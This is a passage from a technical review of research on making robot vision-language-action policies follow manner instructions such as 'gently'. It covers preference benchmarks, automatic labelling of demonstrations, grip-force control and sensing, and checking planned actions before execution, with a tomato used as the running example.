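| User profile | 15 | "Prefer red objects", "prefer dairy products" | Which objects the robot handled, and in which steps |

None of the 37 preferences is about force. The closest to "gently" are "slow down" and "avoid sudden acceleration", and one of the skill preferences, "throw instead of placing", is nearly the opposite. People do recognise the type of request on the list. In a small survey, 15 people rated how plausible each preference was in a real home, and motion preferences received the highest average, 9.25 out of 10.

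A program produced nearly all of the roughly 40,800 demonstrations. For each skill, a person gave one demonstration, and a motion planner generated many variations on it. The program then altered these to fit the preference, for example by using fewer intermediate points for "speed up". These demonstrations are probably more consistent than ones recorded by human operators, whose idea of "slowly" would vary between recordings. This should make the preferences easier to learn than they would be in a real kitchen.

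Before any training on preferences, π0.5's satisfaction score for motion preferences (24.4%) was a quarter of its success rate (97.5%). For skill preferences, it completed every attempt and scored 25.0%, the same ratio. This is most likely because every completed attempt received the label 1/4, the lowest above zero.

Neither the paper nor its appendices define the criteria for that label. OpenVLA-OFT completed 70.0% of attempts with motion preferences but scored only 7.3%, so some completed attempts must have received zero, and finishing the task doesn't automatically earn the label. But π0.5's 24.4% still seems close to what a competent policy gets when it ignores the preference, so it would be wrong to conclude that π0.5 did what the user asked a quarter of the time.

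With user profiles, π0.5 scored 19.1% for both success and satisfaction. The preferences in these profiles determine which object or destination is correct, so a robot that ignores the profile usually fails the task as well.

### Learning from preference demonstrations

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on the preference demonstrations using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On layouts from the training data, the policy reached 85.0% success and 82.5% satisfaction across all three preference types. For motion preferences, satisfaction rose from 24.4% to 85.4%, with a success rate of 90.0%.

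Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label among completed attempts. For motion preferences, this average rose from 0.25 before fine-tuning to 0.95 afterwards. At least on familiar layouts, when the fine-tuned robot finished a task, it nearly always did so in the requested manner, and most of the remaining shortfall in satisfaction came from failed tasks.

When the researchers gave the robot the same tasks and preferences in new layouts, success fell to 37.5% and satisfaction to 28.4%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failed tasks, but the average label among completed attempts also fell, from 0.97 to 0.76. The gap between success and satisfaction was largest for user profiles, at 34.0% and 20.6%. This matters for a kitchen robot because a counter's layout changes whenever someone cooks.

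With the total held at about 2,250 demonstrations, training on five layouts worked better than training on two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because they show which parts of the motion belong to the preference. If every recording from one kitchen shows a gentle transfer, a policy could learn to be gentle in that kitchen whatever the instruction says. Once the data includes ordinary transfers in the same kitchen, always being gentle there no longer matches the recordings. Performance remained much lower when both the layout and the task were new.

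A household robot also has to do ordinary jobs when nobody states a preference. Li and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot both to do these jobs and to follow preferences, using the original LIBERO demonstrations for the ordinary jobs. They also tested prompts that only imply a preference. For example, instead of telling the robot to "speed up", they told it that guests would use the food immediately. In the running example, a person might similarly mention that the tomato is very ripe.

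| Training data | Success, no preference stated | Satisfaction, motion | Satisfaction, skill | Satisfaction, profile | Satisfaction, implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tasks only | Not reported | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary tasks, then preference tasks | 52.3% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
| Both mixed together | 91.0% | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% |

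Mixing the data worked better than teaching the two in sequence on almost every measure. Compared with training on preference tasks alone, it greatly improved the response to implied preferences but lowered satisfaction of motion preferences, the type closest to "gently", by 19 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from failed tasks, since task success with motion preferences fell from 90.0% to 66.9% and almost every completed attempt still met the preference.

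It is unclear why motion got worse while the other two types improved. The reported variation is only across ten tests of each trained model, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

### Combined, separated and conflicting preferences

People often have more than one preference about a task, such as wanting a tomato moved slowly and kept close to the counter. Recording every combination would take many demonstrations, so it would be useful if a policy could combine preferences it had learned separately. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences separately, then asked for both at once. It completed the task and met both preferences in 25.0% of attempts, compared with 58.3% in the conditions it had trained on.

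The policy could not follow a preference on its own after training on it only as part of a pair. Although it had also trained on the other preference alone, it completed 37.5% of attempts and scored zero for satisfaction. A robot trained on "slowly and lightly" and on "slowly" might therefore learn nothing usable about "lightly". Someone who wants to control speed and grip separately should record slow transfers with a firm grip and quick transfers with a light one, as well as the more natural combinations.

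When two preferences contradict each other, the benchmark gives credit for whichever one the robot satisfies better. When the prompt stated one preference at a time, success was 73.0% and satisfaction was 63.4%. When it stated both, success fell to 66.0% and satisfaction to 47.8%. The policy did not strongly favour either preference.

If a preference contradicts the task, the benchmark gives priority to the task. The policy completed the task in 33.3% of these attempts, followed the preference instead in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks what the speaker meant, as a person probably would.

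### Labelling new demonstrations automatically

All of this training depends on labelled demonstrations, and a robot needs new demonstrations for most new jobs. Hong and colleagues developed Self-Labeled Preference Transfer to avoid labelling each new set by hand. It assumes that the new demonstrations include the different manners but that nobody has noted which manner each one shows.

The method starts with tasks that do have labels. A single vision-language model learns two skills from them: acting on a stated preference, and recognising the preference in a recording. For recognition, it receives three frames from a recording, the position and orientation of the gripper in each, and a question such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" It answers with one word. The training loss adds the two skills together:

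L = L_action + 0.5 · L_recognition

L_action measures how far the predicted movements are from the operator's, and L_recognition measures how wrong the answers are.

The researchers then freeze a copy of the model, so that further training can't change it, and use it to label the new demonstrations. A program adds each label to the demonstration's instruction, for example "Preference: grasp low". Finally, they fine-tune a second copy of the model on these demonstrations using only the action loss. The robot doesn't run the frozen copy when in use, so the copy doesn't slow it down.

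In simulation, Hong and colleagues tested five preferences with two options each, such as grasping an object low or high, or taking a narrow or wide path around an obstacle. For each preference, the policy learned from eight labelled tasks and then adapted to a new task using 100 unlabelled demonstrations. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. An ordinary vision-language model got 51.8% right, about the same as guessing, but it didn't receive the gripper positions.

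The comparison policy went through the same two rounds of training without the recognition questions or the new labels. It followed the requested preference in 59.4% of attempts on average, while the policy with self-labelling did so in 83.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 84.8%, but the results for the five preferences average 83.8%.) Task success was almost the same, at 88.0% and 89.2%. The preference most relevant to a tomato is release height, because fruit released lower falls a shorter distance. Self-labelling raised preference following for release height from 53% to 81%.

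The method also worked on a real arm when the original and new tasks were quite different. One policy learned to pass near or far from an obstacle while picking and placing objects, then adapted to pushing a bowl. Another learned direct and bank shots in air hockey, then adapted to billiards. Across 40 trials, preference following rose from 52.5% with plain fine-tuning to 92.5% with self-labelling, and task success rose from 90% to 95%.

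### When fine-tuning erases control over manner

Hong and colleagues ran further tests to find out why plain fine-tuning does so badly. They took the policy that had already learned to recognise and act on preferences, and adapted it to the new task in several ways. The table shows results for two preferences: how high on the object the robot grasps, and whether it places the object in the centre or a corner.

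| Adaptation to the new task | Grasp height: success | Grasp height: following | Placement: success | Placement: following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 88% | 67% | 80% |
| Demonstrations without preference labels | 95% | 50% | 69% | 52% |
| Recogniser's labels, shuffled | 92% | 55% | 66% | 50% |
| Recogniser's labels | 95% | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| True labels | 98% | 96% | 84% | 98% |

Before adaptation, the policy could already apply its preferences to the new tasks. Fine-tuning on unlabelled demonstrations then raised success on the grasp-height task from 85% to 95% but lowered preference following from 88% to 50%, the level of chance. These demonstrations showed low and high grasps equally often under the same instruction. Nothing in this training rewarded the policy for continuing to respond to the words "grasp low", and after 1,500 training steps it no longer did.

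The shuffled labels test whether preference phrases in the prompt are enough on their own. Each new demonstration still received a phrase, and the number of "low" and "high" labels stayed the same, but the phrases no longer matched the motions. Preference following again fell to about chance, so the policy needs labels that match what the operator did.

The last two rows also give a reason not to read much into small differences. The recogniser's labels for all 100 grasp-height demonstrations matched the true ones, but preference following still differed by six points. That difference must come from something other than the labels, such as chance in training or testing. For placement, 10% of the recogniser's labels were wrong, which may partly explain the larger gap of 15 points.

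Labelling a few demonstrations by hand is a reasonable alternative. When trained on only ten correctly labelled demonstrations, without the other 90, the policy followed the grasp-height preference in 86% of attempts and the placement preference in 75%. Someone could label ten short videos in a few minutes. Automatic labelling becomes more valuable as the number of tasks and preferences grows.

The same loss occurred when Hong and colleagues combined two preferences, release height and placement. After plain fine-tuning, the policy completed 90.6% of attempts but followed both preferences in only 42.5%. With self-labelling, it completed the same share and followed both preferences in 93.8%. Li and colleagues found 25.0% for combined preferences, but the two results can't be compared fairly because Hong and colleagues' demonstrations included every combination.

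Forgetting can also hurt performance on the task itself. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a policy that learned ordinary tasks first and preference tasks second completed 52.3% of attempts when nobody stated a preference, compared with 91.0% for a policy that learned both together. In both studies, the policy lost an ability that the latest round of training didn't exercise.

This is a practical risk because fine-tuning on a customer's own recordings is a normal way to install a robot policy. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let users of a trial service upload data and fine-tune its latest models. Suppose a café fine-tunes a robot that responds to "gently" using 100 recordings labelled "put the tomato in the bowl". The success rate may well rise, and the staff would have no reason to suspect that the robot had stopped responding to "gently". To find out, they would need to compare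 the grip force with and without the word, both before and after fine-tuning.

Self-labelling could help preserve the response to "gently", but the recogniser would also need fingertip force readings. Hong and colleagues tested only preferences that are visible in the path of the robot or the object, and the recogniser's current inputs, three frames and the gripper's position, don't show how hard the fingers squeeze. The new recordings would also have to include light grips. If the café's staff squeeze every tomato firmly, even a perfect recogniser will label all 100 recordings "firm", and the policy will have no example of how to hold one lightly.

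## How grip and contact force are controlled

Recordings of light grips help only if the policy can command a light grip. Most VLAs output only positions. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot controlled this way keeps trying to reach the commanded position even when it meets unexpected resistance.

### Why a position doesn't set the force

Suppose the policy commands the fingers to close to 5.5 cm apart. The tomato in the running example is 7 cm wide, so the fingers stop at its skin, 1.5 cm wider than commanded (ignoring the slight give of the fruit). How hard they press depends on how the gripper's motor controller responds to that difference.

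A common answer is impedance control, which makes the fingers behave as if a spring and a damper were pulling them towards the commanded position:

F = K_p · (p_target − p) + K_d · (v_target − v)

p is the gap between the fingers and v is how fast it changes. K_p is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, in newtons per metre, and K_d is the damping. A negative F pushes the fingers together. Once the fingers stop moving, the damping term is zero and the steady grip force is roughly the stiffness times the closing distance, which is how far past the object's surface the command lies. The table gives this force for the 7 cm tomato and an 8 cm one, both with the same 5.5 cm command.

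| Stiffness | 7 cm tomato (1.5 cm closing distance) | 8 cm tomato (2.5 cm closing distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 30 N | 50 N |
| 500 N/m | 7.5 N | 12.5 N |
| 200 N/m | 3 N | 5 N |

The same position command can therefore produce anything from 3 to 50 N. Only the softest setting keeps the force on both tomatoes between the 2.4 N needed to hold them and the 10 N limit that protects them. A policy could get 5 N from the stiffest setting by commanding a closing distance of 2.5 mm, but each millimetre of error would then change the force by 2 N, and a tomato's width is hard to judge that precisely from a camera image.

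Damping matters most at the moment of contact. According to Wu and colleagues, the impact force is roughly proportional to the damping times the closing speed. For example, at 5 cm per second, damping of 100 N·s/m gives about 5 N, while 10 N·s/m gives about 0.5 N.

Admittance control works in the other direction. It measures the force and adjusts the position:

extra closing = k · (F_target − F_measured)

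If the gain k is 0.8 mm per newton, the target force is 5 N and the sensors read 8 N, the fingers gripping a tomato open by 2.4 mm. This method requires a force sensor, but nobody has to know the tomato's width in advance.

Both kinds of controller can run much faster than a VLA. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the VLA produces a new batch of movements about three times a second, while the controller updates 1,000 times a second. The VLA can therefore choose a force or stiffness, but a faster controller has to maintain it.

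### Recording the same motion at several forces

Tabero trains a VLA to output forces as well as positions. Existing datasets contain few examples of different forces, so Wu and colleagues made their own from LIBERO's simulated demonstrations. They replayed the recorded movements in a second simulator, using a gripper with touch sensors in its fingertips. They did this at gripper stiffnesses of 2,000, 500 and 200 N/m, lowering the damping along with the stiffness, and call these settings 100%, 25% and 10% force. In one pick-up task, the average grip force was 89.9, 23.0 and 9.9 N, roughly proportional to the stiffness.

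The researchers kept only the replays that still completed the task. For tasks of picking up an object and putting it in a basket, they kept 84% of replays at full force, 87% at the 25% setting and 73% at the 10% setting. Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, they kept 60%, 50% and 36%, respectively.

They then added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for full-force recordings, and "gently" or "softly" to the others. The adverb could come at the start or the end, as in "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket gently".

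In this data, "gently" describes a gripper setting, regardless of how fragile the object is. If the original command is "close", the closing distance is about the width of the object, so the gripper squeezes wider objects harder. At the 10% setting, the average grip force ranged from 3.4 to 9.9 N across the ten basket tasks. By the same calculation, the grip force on the 7 cm tomato would be 200 N/m × 0.07 m = 14 N, which exceeds the tomato's 10 N limit, yet the recording would be labelled "gently".

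### From a predicted force to a squeeze

The model is a modified π0. Besides the camera images and the instruction, it receives the positions of the markers in both fingertips, at rest and over the last eight frames. A small network compresses these positions, 3,564 numbers in all, before they enter the main model. Six of the model's 13 outputs are predicted forces, three for each fingertip, and the rest describe the gripper's pose and opening.

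The training loss is a weighted average of squared errors:

L = (1/D) · Σ w_d · e_d²

D is the number of outputs and e_d is the error in output d. The weight w_d is 1 for the position outputs and λ for the force outputs. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in the full model. If λ is zero, errors in the force outputs have no effect on training.

A fixed controller, which involves no learning, then carries out the predictions. It moves the fingers to the predicted opening and adds an admittance correction of 0.8 mm per newton. It also multiplies the predicted grip force by 1.6 before using it as the target, which looks odd until one works through an example. Suppose the predicted opening puts the fingers exactly at the tomato's surface and the predicted grip force is 5 N, so the target is 8 N. With the gripper's stiffness at 2,000 N/m, the fingers settle where

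F = 2,000 × 0.0008 × (8 − F)

which gives F = 4.9 N, almost exactly the prediction. If the target were 5 N, the same calculation would give 3.1 N. The correction squeezes only while the measured force is below the target, so the force always settles short of it, and the multiplier makes up the difference. When Wu and colleagues removed either the multiplier or the correction, the measured force no longer followed the prediction accurately.

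The controller can also move the arm to regulate the applied force. The researchers tested only grip control because the pushes in their tasks were small.

### How much lighter "gently" was

For the main tests, Wu and colleagues used nine tasks of putting groceries in a basket and trained a separate model on each of three datasets. Every dataset includes both full-force and gentle recordings. The gentle recordings use 25% force in the mild dataset and 10% in the extreme one. Those in the third dataset also use 10%, but this dataset records the gripper only as open or closed, and its model has no touch input. During testing, the gripper's own stiffness stayed at the full-force setting for all three models.

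| Training data | Adverb | Task success | Average grip force | Peak grip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (25%) | Firmly, tightly | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| Mild (25%) | Gently, softly | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| Extreme (10%) | Firmly, tightly | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| Extreme (10%) | Gently, softly | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
| Extreme, open/close, no touch | Firmly, tightly | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
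| Extreme, open/close, no touch | Gently, softly | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

In the two models with touch sensing, a single adverb lowered the average grip force by 73% and 89%. This is direct evidence that a VLA can adjust its grip in response to a word. The mild setting lowered task success by 8 percentage points, and the extreme one lowered it by 34, since a very light grip lets objects slip.

The peak forces are less reassuring. Even with "gently", the extreme model's grip force peaked at 11.4 N, which would exceed the tomato's 10 N limit, although the average was well below that. Its average applied force fell from 1.5 N with "firmly" to 0.4 N with "gently", but the peak fell only from 6.9 to 5.1 N, so bumps and hard landings seem to have remained almost as forceful.

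The trained models also gripped with a little over half the force of the demonstrations in their training data at every setting, and it is unclear why. The replayed demonstrations averaged about 55, 16 and 7 N at the three settings over the ten basket tasks, nine of which the researchers used here. The models reproduced the ratio between firm and gentle much better than the force in newtons.

### Which part of the system made the difference

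The model without touch gripped equally hard whichever adverb it received. The open/close recordings are enough to explain this, though Wu and colleagues attribute it to the missing touch input. In that dataset, a gentle grasp and a firm one contain the same command, "close", and differ only in the simulated gripper's stiffness. The model did not control stiffness, and the researchers set it to full force for the test, so the 87% success rate under "gently" is the success rate of a firm grip. Even with perfect touch sensing, the model could not have commanded a lighter one.

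Further tests on the extreme dataset separate the effect of touch input from the effect of training on force.

| Touch input to the model | Trained to predict force | Success, firm | Success, gentle | Grip, firm | Grip, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 0% | 0.0 N | 0.0 N |
| Marker motion | No | 40% | 1% | 2.9 N | 2.0 N |
| None | Yes | 82% | 45% | 30.4 N | 3.1 N |
| Marker motion | Yes | 86% | 52% | 32.4 N | 3.7 N |

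Training the model to predict forces had a far larger effect than giving it touch input. After this training, a model with no touch input gripped with 30.4 N for "firmly" and 3.1 N for "gently". Adding the markers raised success by 4 percentage points for firm grips and 7 for gentle ones. The form of the touch input also mattered, since feeding fingertip forces into the part of the model that generates actions gave only 31% success for gentle grips, lower than with no touch input.

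The models without force training probably failed because the recordings store the gripper's opening as the actual gap between the fingers, which during a grasp is about the width of the object. A controller that moves the fingers to that gap barely squeezes, and these models had not learned a useful force to add.

Wu and colleagues conclude in a conference poster that vision alone cannot regulate contact forces. This is true of the whole system, since the controller needs fingertip readings to reach its target. But the policy can choose a reasonable target mostly from the instruction and the images, at least for nine familiar groceries. Touch input to the policy could matter more for an unfamiliar tomato, which might start to slip in a light grip.

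### "Lightly" and "forcefully"

Wu and colleagues also gave the models trained on the extreme dataset two adverbs that were not in the training data. The table shows the average grip force for three forms of touch input.

| Adverb | Marker motion | Touch images | Fingertip forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently, softly | 3.7 N | 3.6 N | 3.3 N |
| Lightly (new) | 14.5 N | 10.6 N | 9.5 N |
| Forcefully (new) | 18.1 N | 11.8 N | 11.0 N |
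| Firmly, tightly | 32.4 N | 30.6 N | 28.5 N |

Wu and colleagues interpret these intermediate forces as matching the words' meanings and as a sign of some ability to generalise. All three models did grip harder for "forcefully" than for "lightly", so something about the words seems to have carried over. But "lightly" produced about three to four times the force of "gently", although the two words mean nearly the same thing. "Forcefully" should have been close to "firmly", but was about halfway between the two trained levels in one model and less than a third of the way up in the other two. The forces for the two new words differed by only 1.2 to 3.6 N. A model that mostly failed to recognise either word and defaulted to a force between the two trained levels would give similar numbers.

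Averages also don't show whether the robot used about 14.5 N every time or gripped gently on some attempts and firmly on others. The peak grip force for "lightly" was 40.8 N, so at least some of those grips were hard. A robot told to pick up the tomato "lightly" could still crush it.

All of Tabero's tests took place in simulation, with groceries that cannot bruise. Wu and colleagues are developing a way to collect similar data on physical robots.

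### Letting a language model set the stiffness

Retraining a VLA to predict force requires force data. CompliantVLA-adaptor avoids this by leaving the VLA's position commands unchanged and adjusting how stiffly the arm follows them. About once a second, a general vision-language model (GPT-4o-mini in Zhang and colleagues' example) receives camera images, the instruction and the measured forces. It classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching, in contact or withdrawing, and sets a stiffness and damping for each direction. The prompt specifies the highest stiffness in free motion, where accuracy matters, and the lowest in contact. It also specifies less stiffness along the direction of motion than across it, so the arm can yield to an obstacle ahead without drifting sideways.

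The model is too slow to react to a collision, so the fast controller reduces the arm's stiffness when the measured force is too high. It multiplies the stiffness by a factor that can fall from 1 to 0.2, so 500 N/m can drop to 100 N/m before the model's next output.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and closing a drawer, with three existing VLAs. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure if the contact force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. Average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the best result for any single pairing of task and model rose from 54% to 76%. On average, more than four in five attempts still failed. The starting rate was far below what models of this kind achieve on such benchmarks when force isn't limited.

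On a real arm, the system used stiffness values of 400 to 600 N/m for wiping a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 N/m for pushing a 3 kg box. The experiments varied the task but not the adverb in the instruction, so they don't show whether adding "gently" would lower the stiffness further. Contact force also depends on how far past the surface the commanded position is. At 400 N/m, an arm commanded to a position 5 cm inside the whiteboard still presses with 20 N.

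### Testing more than one force level

In *Opt2VLA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot responds to three adverbs while lifting a box, pushing a box against the wall of a shelf and wiping a table. The VLA outputs a contact force and target positions for the hands and feet. Each task has its own controller, trained by trial and error in simulation to produce that force and those positions. In the training data, "gently" corresponds to forces up to about 7 N, "firmly" to 7–14 N and "strongly" to 14–20 N.

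An attempt counts as a joint success only if the robot completes the task, the average force commanded by the VLA is within 2 N of the range for the adverb, and the average measured force is within 5 N of the command. In simulation, a baseline without feedback from the robot's joints completed the task in 81.1% of attempts. It completed the task and commanded a suitable force in 53.3%, and met all three conditions in 40.0%. The best version reached 94.4%, 90.0% and 82.2% on the same measures.

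A robot that always uses a light touch can pass a test of "gently" even if it doesn't respond to the word. When lifting the box, the baseline had a joint success rate of 100% for "gently" but 0% for both "firmly" and "strongly". If Liu and colleagues had tested only "gently", the baseline would have looked better than their best version, which scored 80% for "gently", 90% for "firmly" and 60% for "strongly".

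The best version also uses a history of the torques in the robot's upper-body joints, which change when it presses on something. As in Tabero, the way this information enters the model made a large difference. Passing the histories through a separate encoder gave 74.4% joint success, while appending them to the model's other inputs gave 27.8%, below the baseline. Training the separate-encoder version to also predict future torques raised its joint success to 82.2%.

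Liu and colleagues also tested the controllers on the physical robot, using external sensors to measure the force. The average error was 1.7 N for lifting, 3.9 N for pushing and 7.0 N for wiping. The wiping error is as large as the whole "gentle" range. The measured force still rose steadily with the commanded force, so the robot could wipe harder or more lightly on request, but it did not accurately apply the force commanded.

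### Giving the policy a force limit or a weight

Instead of an adverb, a policy can receive a number. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a humanoid to hug people, shake hands and handle soft objects with a force limit that the user can change. During training, a simple model of the upper body treats each hand, elbow and shoulder as a mass on a spring and damper, which pull it towards its target position with a force f. If f exceeds the limit τ, the model scales it down:

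f_limited = min(1, τ / ‖f‖) · f

Suppose a hand is 10 cm from its target and the spring has an illustrative stiffness of 300 N/m. The force would be 30 N, so a 10 N limit scales it down to one third. During training, the limit changes every five seconds to a random value between 5 and 15 N, and the policy receives the current value as one of its inputs. The policy earns reward for moving as the simple model would.

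Lu and colleagues report lower peak contact forces than with the policies they compared, both in simulation and on a real robot, with no loss in task success. Their robot shook hands at 5 N and handled a balloon, which the other policies could not manage. In a kitchen, a language model could translate "gently" into a force limit near the bottom of the range. But the formula limits force only in the simple model, which the robot learns to imitate. In real contact, the robot tends to stay within the limit but is not guaranteed to, so a hard limit for the tomato would need separate enforcement.

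A user could also set how much force matters relative to something else. For humanoids, this use of preference-conditioned reinforcement learning comes from Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*. Their robot walks, and the conflict is between following a joystick and giving way when someone pulls on it. With v as the robot's velocity, v_c as the commanded velocity and F as the external force, the two rewards are

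r_c = exp(−‖v − v_c‖² / σ)

r_f = exp(−‖v − k·F‖² / σ)

Here σ sets how quickly a reward falls as the error grows, and k converts a force into the velocity it should cause. The total reward is w_c · r_c + w_f · r_f, plus a weighted term for things like balance and energy use. The weights w_c and w_f always sum to 2. Each training episode draws w_c at random between 0 and 2, and the policy receives the weights as input, so it learns a range of compromises between the two rewards. In simulation, the researchers could change the weights while the robot was walking, and it moved smoothly from one behaviour to the other.

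With all the weight on compliance, a person could lead the real robot with a pull of about 10 N, compared with more than 25 N for an ordinary walking policy. The compliant setting also stayed upright in all 20 simulated trials with pushes of 40 N, compared with 45% of trials for the ordinary policy. A later system, *PCHC* (2026), applies the same general idea to the choice between speed and energy use.

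The weights work like the one in the earlier choice between a quick and a careful tomato transfer, except that the user can change them without retraining. An equivalent policy for an arm might take one weight for speed and another for a light grip, but Leng and colleagues tested only walking.

### When force sensing helps a policy

In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether every policy benefits from a force sensor, using almost 2,500 attempts on a real arm with a sensor at its wrist. They distinguish precision failures, in which the robot can't make a small enough correction, from force failures, in which it doesn't respond to what it is pressing against. For example, missing a socket by less than a millimetre when inserting a plug is a precision failure, while stopping before the plug is fully in is a force failure.

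The researchers addressed fine corrections and force sensing separately. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps, and it learns fine corrections from training examples with little noise left. Ordinary fine-tuning includes few of these examples, so the researchers made them about six times as common. They then added the current force reading and the previous two seconds of readings as inputs. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts.

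| Task | π0.5 | With more low-noise training | With force input as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug | 30% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Pushing a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Inserting a key to the right depth | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 66% |

Force input helped most with the button and the key, where the images don't show when to stop. The key test used identical-looking keys of different lengths to ensure this. Force input made no clear difference to the plug and the USB connector, where the main problem was alignment. π0.5 erased the whiteboard every time without force input, because the arm's impedance controller kept the eraser pressed against the board.

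A policy can also receive force readings but make little use of them. Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested for this by retraining policies with random noise in place of the readings. Their own policy's success fell from 75% to 17.5% on the button task and from 60% to 5% on the key task, so it had relied on the readings. They also tested ForceVLA and TA-VLA, two earlier designs for adding force to a VLA, which they had rebuilt on π0.5. ForceVLA did clearly worse only on the key task, and TA-VLA did not do significantly worse on any of the three tasks.

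Other results make touch look more useful. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, pressed identical shapes against touch sensors and force sensors to collect 10 million matched readings, then trained a network on these readings to extract force information from touch images. Adding this network to π0.5 raised average success on seven real tasks from 37.1% to 64.8%. On whiteboard erasing, success rose from 33.3% to 60%, although π0.5 alone had reached 100% in Parés-Morlans and colleagues' version of the task. The two studies used different training data and equipment, and may have counted success differently, but a compliant controller could account for part of the gap. Touch input adds less when the controller already keeps the pressure steady.

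In grasping chocolates, the task closest to picking up a tomato, the robot succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts with touch sensing and 11 of 15 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Gripping a tomato is more like the key task than the whiteboard task, because the camera can't show when the grip is firm enough. A wrist sensor like the one in Parés-Morlans and colleagues' experiments would miss most of the squeeze, so the force has to be measured at the fingertips. Tabero's results suggest connecting the fingertip readings to the grip controller first. An engineer who also feeds the readings to the policy can repeat the noise test, but should compare grip force when the instruction says "gently" as well as the success rate.

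## How planned actions are checked before the robot carries them out

A policy that usually grips lightly on request will still squeeze too hard on some attempts. Fingertip sensors detect the squeeze only once it has begun, so several research groups have built checks that run before the arm moves. These checks use the randomness in many newer policies, which can produce different motions from the same images and instruction.

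In a generate-and-test loop, the policy proposes several short motions and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A program called a verifier then scores each predicted outcome against a requirement. The robot carries out the highest-scoring motion, or the first part of it, then takes new readings and repeats the loop. Researchers call this inference-time steering because it changes what the robot does without retraining the policy.

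### Choosing among three grasps

Suppose the policy proposes three ways to grasp the tomato, and a model predicts the grip force for each. The grip has to stay above 2.4 N to hold the fruit and below 10 N to protect it. The robustness value for both rules together is the smaller of the two margins. (The forces are illustrative.)

| Proposed grasp | Lowest grip while holding | Highest grip | Robustness value |
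|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 7 N | 14 N | −4 N |
| Medium | 5 N | 7 N | 2.6 N |
| Light | 3 N | 4 N | 0.6 N |

The verifier rejects the quick grasp. If it then picks the grasp with the highest robustness value, the robot will use the medium grasp, although the user said "gently". This value is higher the farther the grip force stays from both limits, so the best steady grip is always 6.2 N, halfway between them. It makes more sense to use the limits only to reject grasps, and then choose the lightest one left. But the light grasp has just 0.6 N to spare, so if the predictions are often wrong by 1 N, the medium grasp is safer.

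Now suppose the three grasps peak at 14, 12 and 11 N. A loop that always runs the best proposal will choose 11 N and may bruise the tomato. The loop needs a minimum score and a fallback when no proposal reaches it, such as drawing more proposals or stopping to tell the user. Drawing more helps only if the policy sometimes proposes a light enough grip. If it has learned only firm grips, even hundreds of proposals may not include a gentle one. If one proposal in ten is light enough, a set of five will include at least one 41% of the time, and a set of ten 65% of the time.

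### Vision for the plan, touch for the grip

Wu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, check planned actions with a visual verifier and a tactile one. The visual verifier needs a longer prediction, because it may take a while to see which cup a robot is heading for, whereas a change in grip can be brief and hard to pick out in a long prediction. The researchers also found that adding the two scores works badly, since a motion that heads for the right place can score well even with the wrong grip.

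The ViTaL system begins with ten proposed motions of 16 steps each. A world model, a network trained to predict future sensor readings, estimates what the cameras and a fingertip touch sensor would register after each motion. *Robometer*, the reward model whose scores led another robot to open more wrong drawers, rates how well the predicted images match the instruction. ViTaL keeps the highest-rated motion.

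The tactile stage then adjusts the first eight steps of that motion. It adds some noise to them, then removes the noise in four rounds, each time shifting the steps towards a better predicted touch score. In principle, this can produce a lighter grip than any of the ten proposals, although the result has to stay close to the chosen plan.

Networks convert the predicted touch pattern and a short written description into lists of numbers, and the touch score measures how closely the two match. When the robot moves liquid with a dropper, the description starts as "grasp lightly". Once the visual score passes 0.7, the description changes to "grasp heavily" for 40 steps so that the robot squeezes the liquid out. For the tomato, the description could stay "grasp lightly" throughout.

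The researchers tested ViTaL on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task. Depending on the task, the robot had to wipe marks of a given colour off a whiteboard, insert a peg into the correct hole with about 1 mm of clearance, or transfer liquid to the correct cup and put the dropper back. The researchers steered two versions of the policy, one that used only cameras and one that also used touch readings.

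| Task | Cameras only | Cameras only, with ViTaL | Cameras and touch | Cameras and touch, with ViTaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 30% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Inserting a peg | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Transferring liquid | 30% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

The average gain for the camera-only policy is 48 percentage points (51% in the abstract). In the liquid task, adding touch readings worked almost as well as steering the camera-only policy. In the wiping task, touch readings made no difference without steering.

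The researchers tested the verifiers on pairs of attempts that people had ranked. Using predicted outcomes, the visual verifier matched the human ranking on 85.0% of pairs and the tactile verifier on 81.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same on actual recordings, so the predictions seem to preserve most of the information the verifiers need.

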